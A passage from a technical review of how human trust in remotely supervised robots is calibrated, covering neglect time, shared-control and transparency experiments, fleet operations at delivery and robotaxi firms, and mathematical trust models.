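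They also argue that trust can change gradually, without an obvious failure. In one of their group's experiments, 22 people each worked with two wheeled robots in a space of about 200 square metres. At one point the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. One participant, whose robot had not come to help, said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in trust correlated with how closely the person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Tracking these movements could provide an early warning in a shared space, but not for a supervisor in another city. The interruption is relevant to remote work, where a network fault can make a working robot look unresponsive.

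In 2020 Ewart de Visser and colleagues published a theory of longitudinal trust calibration, which follows trust through the life of a human-robot team. It distinguishes trust repair, which corrects undertrust, from trust dampening, which corrects overtrust. A robot might dampen trust by warning that the next task may be too hard for it. In the hospital, such a warning before a delivery would be more useful than an apology afterward. The theory also proposes that past interactions build goodwill, called relationship equity, which affects how people respond to later events. A supervisor might then forgive a failure by a robot that had worked well for months, but give up on a new robot after the same failure.

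The experiments on failure described here were too short to test that idea. The hospital experiment took about an hour, and its participants never worked with the same named robot twice. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research on logistics professionals who used an AI planning system over a longer period. Their trust in the system rose even though it still made mistakes, because they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small adjustments.

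## How does trust affect the way a human and a robot work together?

Trust affects a team's results by changing how often the supervisor looks at a robot and how soon she steps in, and so how much attention she has left for other work. If she supervises only one robot, misjudging it harms only that robot's task, but if she supervises several, another may be stuck while she attends to one that doesn't need her.

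### Neglect time

Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before it needs help. It depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. A delivery robot might run for half an hour on an empty pavement and for two minutes near a building site. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to get the robot going again. If N is the neglect time and I the interaction time, she can help N / I other robots while one robot runs by itself. The most robots she can keep going is therefore

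N / I + 1

Suppose each robot runs for 10 minutes before it gets stuck, and an operator needs 2 minutes to free it. She can look after six robots. Now suppose she has only four. Each visit takes 2 minutes, during which the robot is stopped, and afterwards the robot can run for another 10 minutes, whether or not it was stuck when she arrived. In this example, trust is her belief about the neglect time, which is how long a robot can run without her help.

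| Her belief about neglect time | When she actually returns to each robot | Robots working, on average | Her free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (calibrated) | After 10 minutes | 3.3 | 33% |
| 4 minutes (undertrust) | After 6 minutes | 3.0 | 0% |
| 16 minutes (overtrust) | After 16 minutes | 2.2 | 56% |

Overtrust reduces the team's output by a third, because each robot stands still for 6 minutes before the operator comes back to it. Undertrust reduces output by only a tenth, which an employer who counted only deliveries would hardly notice, but it leaves her no free time. She would like to return to each robot after 4 minutes, but a round of all four takes 8, so she never catches up.

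With six robots, a supervisor with undertrust keeps as many working as one with calibrated trust. A full round takes 12 minutes, so she reaches each robot just as it gets stuck, however little she trusts it, and an average of 5.0 robots are working. The supervisor with too much trust still returns after 16 minutes and keeps an average of only 3.3 working. A seventh robot would raise her average to 3.9 because she has time to spare, but it would not help the other two supervisors, who are already busy all the time.

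The example assumes that the supervisor visits the robots in strict rotation. A real supervisor may keep going back to the one she trusts least, so the example doesn't show that overloading people corrects undertrust.

### Dividing attention among several drones

In the four-drone experiment that de Visser and colleagues describe, people who knew that one drone was right only 70% of the time also made unnecessary extra checks on the three drones that were always right. Distrust of one drone seems to have spread to the others.

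When time is short, a supervisor can catch more mistakes by concentrating her checks on a faulty drone. Suppose four drones each send ten images, she has time to check twelve, and the faulty drone makes three mistakes on average. If she checks three images from each drone, she catches an average of 0.9 of those mistakes. If she checks all ten from the faulty drone, she catches all of them and has two checks left.

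The operator can do this only if she knows which drone to doubt, and the participants who weren't told how accurate each drone was showed no clear sign of knowing. In a swarm of dozens, she could not judge each drone separately even if someone told her its accuracy, and a few erratic drones might lower her trust in the whole group.

### Trust and workload when human and robot steer together

Trust has less opportunity to affect attention under shared control, because the human steers the whole time. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, had 24 people aged 18 to 32 steer a robot arm in the next room. Participants watched a computer rendering of the arm on a screen and moved a handle to make the arm's tip follow a curved path for 10 seconds. The software had the correct position for the arm and commanded it to a weighted average of that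 position and the participant's. While steering, participants tapped a rhythm from memory, a common way to measure how much attention a main task leaves free.

Each participant worked at low and high levels of autonomy. The analysis compared a weight of 0.2 on the software's command with a weight of 0.8. Participants were not told the level, but noticed the difference.

| Measure | Software's weight 0.2 | Software's weight 0.8 | Clear difference? |
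|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracking error | 2.16 cm | 0.83 cm | Yes |
| Tapping error, short intervals | 7.5% | 5.5% | No |
| Tapping error, long intervals | 8.1% | 6.8% | No |
| Reported workload | Higher | Lower | Yes |
| Reported trust | Lower | Higher | Yes |

People felt that the task was less demanding when the software did more, but neither their tapping nor their pupils showed a clear difference in mental load. Pan and colleagues suggest that engagement may have confounded these measures, since participants often said that high autonomy made accurate tracking "more manageable and interesting". The researchers had expected the link between workload and trust to depend on the level of autonomy, but found no clear evidence that it did (p = 0.34).

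Trust was higher when tracking error was lower (a correlation of −0.56), but this is little evidence of how trust affects performance. Participants could not choose the level of autonomy, so trust could not have improved their tracking by making them rely on the software more. The correlation also combines data from both levels of autonomy. High autonomy raised trust and reduced error. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that this would produce a correlation of about −0.4 even if trust and error were unrelated within each level. Pan and colleagues warn that the higher trust ratings may reflect people's comfort with better performance rather than greater trust in the robot.

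The blending formula explains most of the improvement in tracking. When the software's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the human's share falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the same hand movements should produce a quarter of the error, or 0.54 cm. The actual error was 0.83 cm. Some of the excess may come from the arm lagging behind its commands. Participants may also have steered less carefully, because a badly placed hand now made little visible difference on the screen. Even so, the team tracked the path far better at the higher software weight.

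### When a remote arm makes mistakes

The software in that experiment was always right. Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested both reliable and unreliable software with the same 13 people. Participants watched a robot arm through cameras and used it to sort coloured objects into boxes. They did this in three ways:

- In manual control, they moved the arm with a hand-held controller.
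- In what the paper calls shared control, they moved the arm close to an object or box, then pressed a button to have the software grasp or place the object. Human and software took turns, so no blending of commands took place.
- In supervisory control, the software did everything, and the human confirmed its actions or corrected them.

In the first part, the software made no mistakes. The researchers estimated mental workload from participants' pupils and eye movements, and physical workload from their arm positions.

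| Average | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Mental workload | 77% | 50% | 33% |
| Physical workload | 76% | 58% | 26% |
| Share of time looking at the task | 71% | 63% | 48% |

Supervisory control was best on speed and workload, and 12 of the 13 participants preferred it. Participants using it also looked away from the task about half the time. This free attention is the main benefit of autonomy for an operator with several robots, but she could miss a mistake while she is looking away.

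In the second part, the software made one to three mistakes in every six actions. Some were sequence errors, such as picking up the wrong object. In others, the action was right but the robot missed its grasp or put the object down in the wrong spot. More mistakes generally meant slower work. Supervisory control no longer had a clear advantage over shared control in mental workload, perhaps because participants had to watch more carefully to catch mistakes.

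Of the 78 trials with each method, 7 failed under supervisory control and 5 under shared control. That difference is too small to show whether people miss more problems when they watch the robot less.

Most participants kept using the software even when it often failed. Under supervisory control, they typically let it do at least five of the six actions and took over only to fix mistakes. A few gave up on it when mistakes were frequent and did most of the work by hand. Five participants said they would prefer manual control if mistakes were frequent, and five still chose supervisory control. One explained, "I can focus on other duties even if the robot is unreliable".

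Lin and colleagues assume that fewer interventions mean more trust, but they did not ask participants about trust, and their results give good reason to doubt this assumption. The participants saw the software make mistakes in three of six actions. They could fix a mistake as long as they had not yet confirmed the grasp or placement, so failures did little harm. When failures do little harm, it is sensible to use even a robot that nobody trusts much. Twelve of the 13 participants were more willing to use the software if its mistakes were poor grasps than if it chose the wrong object, because a poor grasp took less effort to correct. An engineer can therefore increase reliance without changing trust by making mistakes easy to undo.

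The study is limited because most of its 13 participants were experienced video game players and each had only one robot. The "other duties" were imaginary, so the experiment does not show how well people would use the time they gained.

### Supervision on request

Companies that run large fleets have mostly stopped asking people to decide which robot to watch. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that remote staff in Seoul used to watch every robot continuously, but the monitoring system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. Woowa Brothers, which operates the service, attributes its gains, including faster deliveries, to this change.

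Supervising more than 20 robots per operator, the company's figure, is probably less demanding than it sounds. The fleet covers about 7,000 kilometres a month and operates 14 hours a day, so with 20 robots, each averages about 0.8 kilometres per hour. If the robots travel at walking pace, only three or four are moving at any moment, and the rest are presumably waiting for orders or customers.

When robots request help, the supervisor no longer has to guess their neglect time. In the earlier example, the overtrusting supervisor lost a third of the output because she returned too late, and an alert would have brought her back at once. Robots may still have to wait, because two can get stuck at the same time. If six robots each run for an average of 10 minutes and take an average of 2 minutes to free, but both times vary randomly, a standard queueing calculation gives an average of about 4.0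 working robots instead of 5.0. Robots sometimes wait even though the supervisor is free about a fifth of the time.

Supervisors and their employers must trust that a robot is fine when it isn't asking for help. A sidewalk robot in Los Angeles showed the risk when it kept bumping into a mobility scooter while nobody was steering it. Trust also matters when a robot does ask for help, because the supervisor must decide how to answer, often after only a brief look at a scene she has not been following.

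Driverless vehicles work in a similar way. Waymo reports more than 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 remote agents on duty at any time. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 11,800 hours a week, or at most 1.8 minutes of attention per ride. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff help vehicles, and all seven refused to give a figure. Without it, nobody outside the companies can work out how long a vehicle runs before it needs a human.

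*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the senator more detail about staffing at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Remote specialists answer a truck's requests for help but cannot drive it. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. The specialists work 12-hour shifts, must leave their desks during breaks, and may not use personal devices in ways that distract them. These rules suggest that Aurora worries about attention even though nobody has to watch a truck continuously.

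A robot that stops to wait for help can put other people at risk. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists cases where this happened. In 2025 a food delivery robot blocked a fire truck. In 2026 a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew. The stuck robot in the neglect-time example loses only its own working time, but a minute in front of an ambulance could do far more harm than an hour on an empty pavement. A supervisor or dispatch system therefore has to consider where each robot is stuck as well as how long it has waited.

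Tandon and colleagues also describe about ten robotaxis that stopped together in a San Francisco neighbourhood in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. Staffing based on average demand leaves too few agents for such events. If a power cut stopped 700 Waymo cars at once, each of the 70 agents would face ten requests. If each request took a minute, the last car in each queue would wait nine minutes before anyone looked at it.

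A quick answer can also be wrong, as it was when a remote agent told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus was not showing active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that it was daylight and the weather was clear. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and four other cars passed the bus before the agent answered. If the agent saw those cars pass, they might have concluded that the bus was not loading, but investigators have not yet determined a cause.

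The case also exposes a weakness in the companies' assurance that their vehicles will reject dangerous advice. A vehicle requests help when its software has low confidence, which is also when the software is least able to detect a wrong answer. The agent's judgment and the car's checks are both weaker safeguards than they appear if the agent assumes that the car will reject a bad answer and the car's designers assume that the agent will give a good one.

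These documents show that companies can put one person in charge of many machines by changing who starts an interaction. But none of them reports a measurement of trust, so they can't show whether operators in Seoul trust their robots more than they did in 2025, or whether trust contributed to the gains.

### Does trust improve performance?

If a study finds that teams with more trust complete more deliveries, trust may have helped because the supervisors left good robots alone. But a robot that delivers well also earns trust, so the successful deliveries may have caused the trust. Or a third factor may explain both. For example, a skilled supervisor might get better results from the robot and trust it more after seeing them.

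Researchers can separate these explanations by changing trust while keeping the robot the same. They might tell half the participants that a robot did well in earlier tests and the other half that it did badly, then give everyone the same robot. Any difference in results then can't come from the robot's ability. The hospital experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues came close to this, because the robot succeeded 75% of the time whichever message followed a failure. However, the researchers inferred trust from whether participants sent the robot, so it is hard to use their data to test whether trust leads people to send it.

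Even when the robot's ability is the same, one person can see it fail more often than another by chance. Jiang and colleagues prevented this in their tunnel experiment by showing everyone the same recorded successes and failures, so differences in when people stepped in could not have come from differences in what the robot had done up to that point.

Another approach is to measure trust before each task and see whether it predicts the supervisor's next decision, after accounting for the robot's recent performance. This at least measures trust before the behaviour it is supposed to cause. It is weaker than random assignment, because something unmeasured, such as tiredness, could still affect both trust and the decision.

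Researchers also need to check that their method changes only trust. A message about a robot's past success can improve decisions directly through the information it gives. On the slalom course, drivers who saw an indicator of the robot's confidence chose better between modes without trusting the robot more. If the researchers had measured only driving, they might have attributed the improvement to trust.

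The best test would vary the robot's actual reliability as well as what people hear about it, because more trust should help with a good robot and hurt with a bad one. Under the hospital scoring, steering by hand earns 30 points, while sending a robot earns an average of 42.5 if it succeeds 95% of the time and 12.5 if it succeeds 75% of the time. Suppose a favourable description leads people to send the robot for 70% of deliveries instead of 50%. Their average score rises by 2.5 points with the better robot and falls by 3.5 with the worse one. A researcher who averaged the results for the two robots would find a drop of only half a point and might conclude that trust hardly matters.

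A computer simulation can set trust and reliability separately, which is difficult with people. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of five humans and five robots. In an agent-based model like this one, each simulated person and robot follows programmed rules. The scenario with the lowest final trust had the highest output:

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start (0–100) | Average final trust | Output |
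|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38 | 4.29 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 59 | 3.28 |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73 | 2.15 |

Output is the number of tasks completed per 1,000 units of simulated working time. The low-trust team probably did best because it had the best robots. When Kalluri varied one setting of the model at a time, reliability accounted for 89% of the variation in output and transparency for about 3%. These results do not support Kalluri's suggestion that low trust did no harm because the robots' transparency let the simulated humans verify what the robots did.

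The modeller also chose the starting levels of trust, and the final levels ranked in the same order. Trust in robots set to succeed only 40% of the time rose slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people lost trust after failures. The simulated agents were busy at least 99% of the time in every scenario, so low trust did not leave them idle. A real supervisor who distrusts good robots may be just as busy but get less done because she spends her time on unnecessary checks, as in the neglect-time example.

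The simulation therefore shows that a team can do well with little trust if someone programs it that way, but it is not evidence of how people behave. It also changes too many things at once to be a good test of the model. A more useful comparison would keep reliability at 90% and run the same team with starting trust of 20 and then of 90. Any difference in output would then be the effect of undertrust under the model's rules, and researchers could try the same comparison with people.

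## Does showing the robot's intentions and confidence improve calibration?

A remote supervisor usually has to guess what a robot will do from what it has done before. Engineers can reduce this guesswork with transparency, which means showing her the robot's goals, reasoning or confidence. For example, when a robot arm stops above a row of bottles, her screen could highlight the bottle it is about to pick up, show a 60% chance that the grip will hold, or indicate that glare is hiding the bottle's edge.

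The percentage helps calibration most directly because it estimates the reliability her trust should match. The highlight lets her catch a wrong choice before the arm moves, but it won't show a weak grip. The explanation helps her predict where else the robot will struggle, such as with other shiny products under the same lamp.

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues organised such information in the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) framework. Level 1 covers a machine's current actions and plans, Level 2 its reasoning, and Level 3 its predictions, which would include a chance of success. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes two projects in which operators performed better and considered the machine more trustworthy when it was more transparent. The framework lists what to show but doesn't guarantee that the information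 is right. Early evidence for it was also limited, as only five studies had compared different levels of transparency when DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, reviewed the field.

### Showing which object the robot is heading for

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) studied displays of a robot's goal under shared control. Twenty-five people steered a robot arm with a game controller while software guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. As usual in shared control, the arm followed a weighted average of the person's command and the software's. The weight on the software's command, α, rose with its confidence in the guess.

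Suppose someone moves the arm left at 10 centimetres per second to reach the mustard, but the software has predicted that they want the sports drink and commands 10 centimetres per second to the right. If α is 0.3, the arm still moves left, at 4 centimetres per second. If α is 0.7, it moves right at the same speed. A confident wrong prediction can therefore move the arm away from the object the person wants, and without a display they have to work out why.

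Participants did two tasks. In the shelving task, they put drinks on the top shelf and mustard on the bottom one. In the sorting task, they picked a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can out of a cluttered group of six objects and put each in its recycling bin. Everyone did both tasks under six conditions and then chose a favourite:

| Condition | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
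|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Best guess highlighted on screen | 24% | 48% |
| All candidates on screen, with confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
| Best guess spoken aloud | 12% | 16% |
| Likely candidates and their confidence scores spoken aloud | 0% | 8% |

All four kinds of feedback increased alignment, the share of time that the software's guess matched the object the person was supposed to move. The researchers found no significant difference between the four, including between showing the full set of candidates and showing only the best guess. The software was identical throughout, so the improvement came from how people steered. Someone who sees the wrong bottle light up can push the joystick more decisively towards the right one.

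Feedback also reduced the paper's "corrective inputs", which were really changes in the software's guess. This measure is imperfect because a wrong guess that nobody corrects counts as zero corrections. But alignment also rose, so the arm probably did settle on the right object sooner.

Trust improved less consistently. In the sorting task, highlighting the best guess raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, and no other kind of feedback had a significant effect. In the shelving task, no kind of feedback significantly affected trust. One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving, but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

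The experiment shows better coordination, but Belsare and colleagues did not compare trust with the arm's reliability, so it can't show whether calibration improved. The confidence scores would not have helped much with calibration anyway, because they covered only which object the person wanted, not how likely the arm was to drop it.

### Showing the chance of success

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested a robot's reports about its own success. They recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid, switching between teleoperation and autonomy whenever they liked. The map showed only the area near the robot and where it had already been. Falling into a crater ended the task in either mode. Debris knocked the robot into a random neighbouring square, but only when it was driving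 itself.

Before each task, the software simulated the course 100 times. Each simulated run gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for a crater and lost 1 for every move. The software compared the results above zero with those below it and turned the comparison into a confidence label, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw these labels, and others saw random ones. Everyone also did some tasks without a label.

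The researchers measured how people divided control with

control proportion = (a_robot − a_human) / (a_robot + a_human)

where each a is a number of moves. If the robot makes 30 moves and the human makes 10, the control proportion is 20/40, or 0.5. It is 1 when the robot does everything and −1 when the human does.

People failed less often with genuine reports than with none, though they also abandoned more tasks, perhaps because a poor report warned them that the course was hard. They steered more when the label was "bad" or "very bad" and relied on the robot more when the label was better. But they tended to follow the labels whether or not these were accurate, so a display can evidently change how much people rely on a robot without improving that reliance.

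Participants still used some autonomy after poor reports, which Conlon and colleagues suggest may reflect a bias towards automation. The payoffs could also explain it. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points, lost 0.1 for each manual move, and lost all their points if they failed. Steering manually through a 30-move course would leave 2 points, so full autonomy would earn more on average if its chance of success was above 40%, even if manual driving never failed.

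Genuine reports did not significantly raise trust (p = 0.06 for ratings of the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability). These p-values are probably too low. Participants rated trust once per group of four tasks, but the roughly 600 degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis counted each rating several times. Participants did trust robots that drove well much more than robots that often moved at random.

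### Better confidence from an equally accurate machine

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared two systems that were equally accurate but differed in how well they estimated their own confidence. The task was image recognition rather than robotics, and the participants were 16 engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, in two rounds of eight.

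Both systems labelled 80% of the images correctly. One used the probability its neural network assigned to the chosen label as its confidence, which can be high even when the label is wrong. The other used a second network trained to predict whether the first network's label was correct. Each system asked for help when its confidence was low. The participant saw the image and the request, but not the label, and had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves.

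In the first round, the system asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold that started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points when a participant ignored a request and rose by five when they stepped in unasked. The averages for each set of 50 images were:

| | Ordinary probability | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's mistakes | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes the participant let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
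| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

With learned confidence, participants made about half as many errors of each kind, which is evidence of better calibration. If they had simply trusted the machine more, they would have taken over less often but let more of its mistakes through. Trust was also about 34% higher, but that alone wouldn't show better calibration, because both systems were right equally often.

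In a second round, a trained model decided when to ask for help, and the results were similar, with trust about 52% higher. All the participants had experience with AI, though, and they could recognise a horse or a ship at a glance. A remote supervisor may find it much harder to tell whether a robot needs help.

### What an overconfident robot does to its supervisor

Accurate confidence matters because a supervisor who believes a wrong figure may ignore her own correct doubts. For example, the inspection robot succeeds 95% of the time in the open and 40% of the time in tunnels, and 75 of every 100 tasks are in the open. Under the grocery scores, its supervisor should let it try when its chance of success is above 57%. Suppose she recognises the danger in half the tunnels without a display and interrupts there.

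| Confidence shown in the open | Confidence shown in tunnels | What she does | Points per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | Interrupts in tunnels | 199 |
| No display | No display | Interrupts in half of the tunnels | 184 |
| 98% | 70% | Lets it try everywhere | 169 |
| 50% | 30% | Interrupts everywhere | 0 |

The operator scores 15 points lower with the overconfident display than with no display. She loses far more with the underconfident one, because it stops her from using the robot where it works well.

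She could learn to correct the overconfident display because it still shows lower confidence in tunnels. If the robot had a 70% chance of success there, she would expect about seven successes in ten attempts. If the true rate were 40%, she would see seven or more only about 5% of the time, so a short record could make her suspicious. But if the display showed 95% everywhere, she could never use it to tell a tunnel from open ground. The ordinary probabilities that Warmsley and colleagues tested had a milder form of this fault, since the scores for right and wrong labels overlapped heavily.

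A robot's confidence can also become inaccurate within a minute of starting a task. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) presents software that reassesses confidence when something unexpected happens. The software first simulates the task and stores the robot's predicted position at each moment. During the task, it compares the robot's actual position with the prediction and calculates a score from 0 (very surprising) to 1 (as expected). If the score falls below a chosen threshold, it simulates the rest of the task again and reports the new confidence.

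In simulated tests, the score averaged 0.88 when the software had an accurate model of the course. It fell to 0.16 when the robot crossed an area that unexpectedly slowed it down and disturbed its movement, and to 0.08 when a wall blocked its path. Each check took about 0.003 seconds, but each reassessment took about 46 seconds, long enough for a robot at walking pace to travel about 60 metres. The display should therefore at least mark the old score as out of date, and in a risky place the robot should stop until the new score is ready.

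### More trust in a faulty robot

A display can raise trust in a faulty robot and still improve decisions about it. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had people search buildings in a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot reported whether each building was safe or dangerous, and the person then chose whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and meant starting the mission again.

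The researchers analysed data from 140 people, each of whom worked with one of six versions of the robot. Three versions were always right, and the other three had a faulty camera and sometimes missed armed gunmen. Depending on the version, the robot gave no explanation, stated its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or reported what each sensor had detected. These explanations came before the person's decision, whereas those in the hospital experiment came after failures.

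With the reliable robot, explanations made no significant difference. With the faulty robot, they raised trust and the share of correct decisions. The published averages also allow a rough estimate of which recommendations people followed, assuming that about one in six was wrong in every group:

| Faulty robot's explanation | Trust (1–7) | Correct decisions | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
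|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 72% | 78% | 57% |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 92% | 96% | 28% |
| Sensor readings | 6.07 | 87% | 91% | 34% |

People who saw either explanation seem to have discriminated better, following more of the good advice and less of the bad. This worked because the robot's confidence was informative. When the faulty camera missed a gunman, other sensors could give conflicting readings, which lowered the stated confidence.

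The trust ratings alone would have suggested a problem, because people trusted the faulty robot about as much as the perfect one when both reported their confidence (6.15 and 6.18). Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because the explanation made it more useful. That seems reasonable, since a scout that is sometimes wrong is more useful if it gives a warning. A single trust score can't separate trust in the robot's verdicts from trust in its warnings.

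Participants who saw only a confidence figure also felt that they understood the robot's decisions, although the figure didn't show how the robot made them. They could tell when to be careful, but they needed the sensor readings to know that the camera needed repair.

Other studies have treated a modest rise in trust as evidence of calibration. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which supervisors of a simulated delivery robot received reports on its expected results and the quality of its planning. These supervisors completed more deliveries than the other groups and reported slightly more trust. The paper interprets the small increase as a sign of reasonable calibration, but trust could rise slightly and still be far too high or too low.

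### Giving a cue only when it is needed

Instead of showing confidence all the time, a system can wait until the supervisor seems to be making a mistake. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, developed a method for doing this:

1. The system estimates its own chance of success, P_auto, and the person's chance of success by hand, P_man.
2. It observes the person's choice. If they rely on the system, it assumes that they expect the system to do better than they would. If they work by hand, it assumes the opposite.
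3. It classifies relying on the system as overtrust if P_man is higher than P_auto, and working by hand as undertrust if P_auto is higher.
4. If the person makes the same kind of mistake in the current task and in at least one of the previous two, it gives a cue immediately after the choice.

In this method, overtrust means making the wrong choice, which is narrower than trusting a robot more than its reliability warrants. Someone who badly overestimates the robot but still works by hand would get no cue.

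The researchers tested the half of the method that deals with overtrust using a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the image or inspected it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a thunderstorm, and an indicator on the screen always showed its reliability. People who inspected the images themselves in the storm were right about 86% of the time, so participants should have stopped relying on the drone when the storm began.

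Without a cue, participants did 15% of inspections by hand in good weather and 22% in the storm, but the difference was not significant. With the written cue "This choice might not be a good idea", the share rose from 17% to 63%. With a red warning sign, a falling tone or a cartoon drone, participants did 37% to 42% of inspections by hand in the storm.

Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the written cue and 60% without one. The differences in accuracy between groups were not significant, but the written cue significantly improved a measure of how well the team distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them. The analysis covered only 116 of the 194 participants, because the others flew the drone off course and ran out of time. If the cues affected who finished, excluding the others could have biased the comparison.

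A second experiment, which Okamura and Yamada (2020) report in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, tested cues for both overtrust and undertrust. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints, and the weather changed after every eight. The table shows the share of inspections they did by hand:

| Order of weather | Cue | First eight | Second eight | Third eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
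| Good, bad, good | None | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, bad, good | Written | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad | None | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad | Written | 45% | 22% | 71% |

When the weather first turned bad, the cue seems to have helped people who were used to a reliable drone, but it made almost no difference to those who started in bad weather. The evidence that it corrects undertrust is weak. When the weather improved, manual work fell significantly only in the group with the cue, but the two groups' rates (22% and 32%) differed by less than the standard error of the difference. By the third period, even people without the cue had begun to adapt.

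Okamura and Yamada conclude that adaptive cues work better than a constant display. This may depend on what other feedback people get. Drivers on the slalom course chose better with a constant confidence indicator, but they also heard a warning after every wrong turn. Nobody told the drone's users whether an inspection was correct, so they had little reason to connect the indicator with mistakes.

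The cue may also have worked as an instruction. It alerted participants when they had made the worse choice, so they could improve their results by obeying it without judging the drone's reliability more accurately. The experimenters did not ask them how reliable they thought the drone was.

This obedience would be dangerous if the system overestimated its own reliability. In the second experiment, people could inspect roads correctly by hand about 79% of the time in bad weather, compared with 50% for the drone. If the system had estimated its own reliability at 85%, it would have classified their sensible manual work as undertrust and warned them against it.

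Comparing P_man with P_auto also leaves out effort. In the earlier hospital example, a worker who succeeded 90% of the time should still have relied on a robot that succeeded 85% of the time, because steering took effort. Under the rule, that decision would count as overtrust. Okamura and Yamada suggest comparing the expected value of each choice instead, which would solve the problem if those values were known.

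### Workload and network delay

Every display draws some of the supervisor's attention away from the robot's surroundings. In the arm experiment, one participant found the spoken confidence scores so distracting that they "couldn't concentrate on the task at all". If a supervisor had 20 robots and each announced a change in confidence every five minutes, three-second announcements would take up a fifth of her time. She could reasonably ask to hear only about changes that cross her threshold for taking over.

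A slow network can make an accurate display misleading. With a round trip of 380 milliseconds, the delay Motional reported for its vehicles, an arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 7.6 centimetres, about the width of a bottle, between the robot sending a picture and receiving the supervisor's response. The supervisor might correct a guess that the software has already replaced, and so direct the robot towards the wrong object. None of the experiments described here tested how network delay affected its display.

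*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of showing a remote driver which ground a robot can cross. An overlay that marks areas as passable or impassable needs little bandwidth but hides how risky each area is. A map with continuous risk values contains more information but can overwhelm the driver. The survey does not test which works better.

They also propose measuring how closely the driver's assessment of the ground matches the robot's. A mismatch could be a useful prompt to look again, because the robot has direct sensor data while the driver may recognise a hazard that the software misses. But if both assessments mistake deep mud for firm soil, they will match perfectly and the robot will still get stuck.

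## How can a robot estimate its supervisor's trust during the task?

Okamura and Yamada's cue appeared only after someone had made the same wrong choice in two of three tasks. To respond sooner, a robot needs a running estimate of its supervisor's trust. Trust is a hidden state, one that software cannot observe and must infer from other evidence. A delivery robot can record its own successes and failures, its supervisor's takeovers and perhaps an occasional rating.

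The robot's successes and failures affect the supervisor's trust, so they help to predict which way it will move. Takeovers and ratings, which are effects of trust, help to check that prediction. Some models use only one kind of evidence, and others combine the two.

### The 1992 time-series model

John Lee and Neville Moray published an early model, based on their simulated pasteurization plant, that researchers still use for comparison. Participants ran the plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation as

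T(t) = φ₁·T(t − 1) + A₁·P(t) + A₁·φ₂·P(t − 1) + A₂·F(t) + A₂·φ₃·F(t − 1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t. P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F records a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights on performance and faults. The three φ terms set how much of the previous trial carries over, and a(t) is random noise.

Suppose φ₁ is 0.8, A₂ is −1 and φ₃ is 0. If performance stays the same, one fault immediately lowers trust by 1 point. The loss shrinks to 0.8 points after one more trial, 0.64 after two, and about a third of a point after five. This fits the plant data reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), where the effects of both brief and continuous faults on trust were spread over several trials.

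Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model comes with no explanation of why trust should be a simple weighted sum, and that it is hard to apply to a new task because someone must first define performance and faults for it. The equation also has no term for the operator's actions, so a robot using it would not change its estimate of her trust if she took over.

### OPTIMo: prediction and correction

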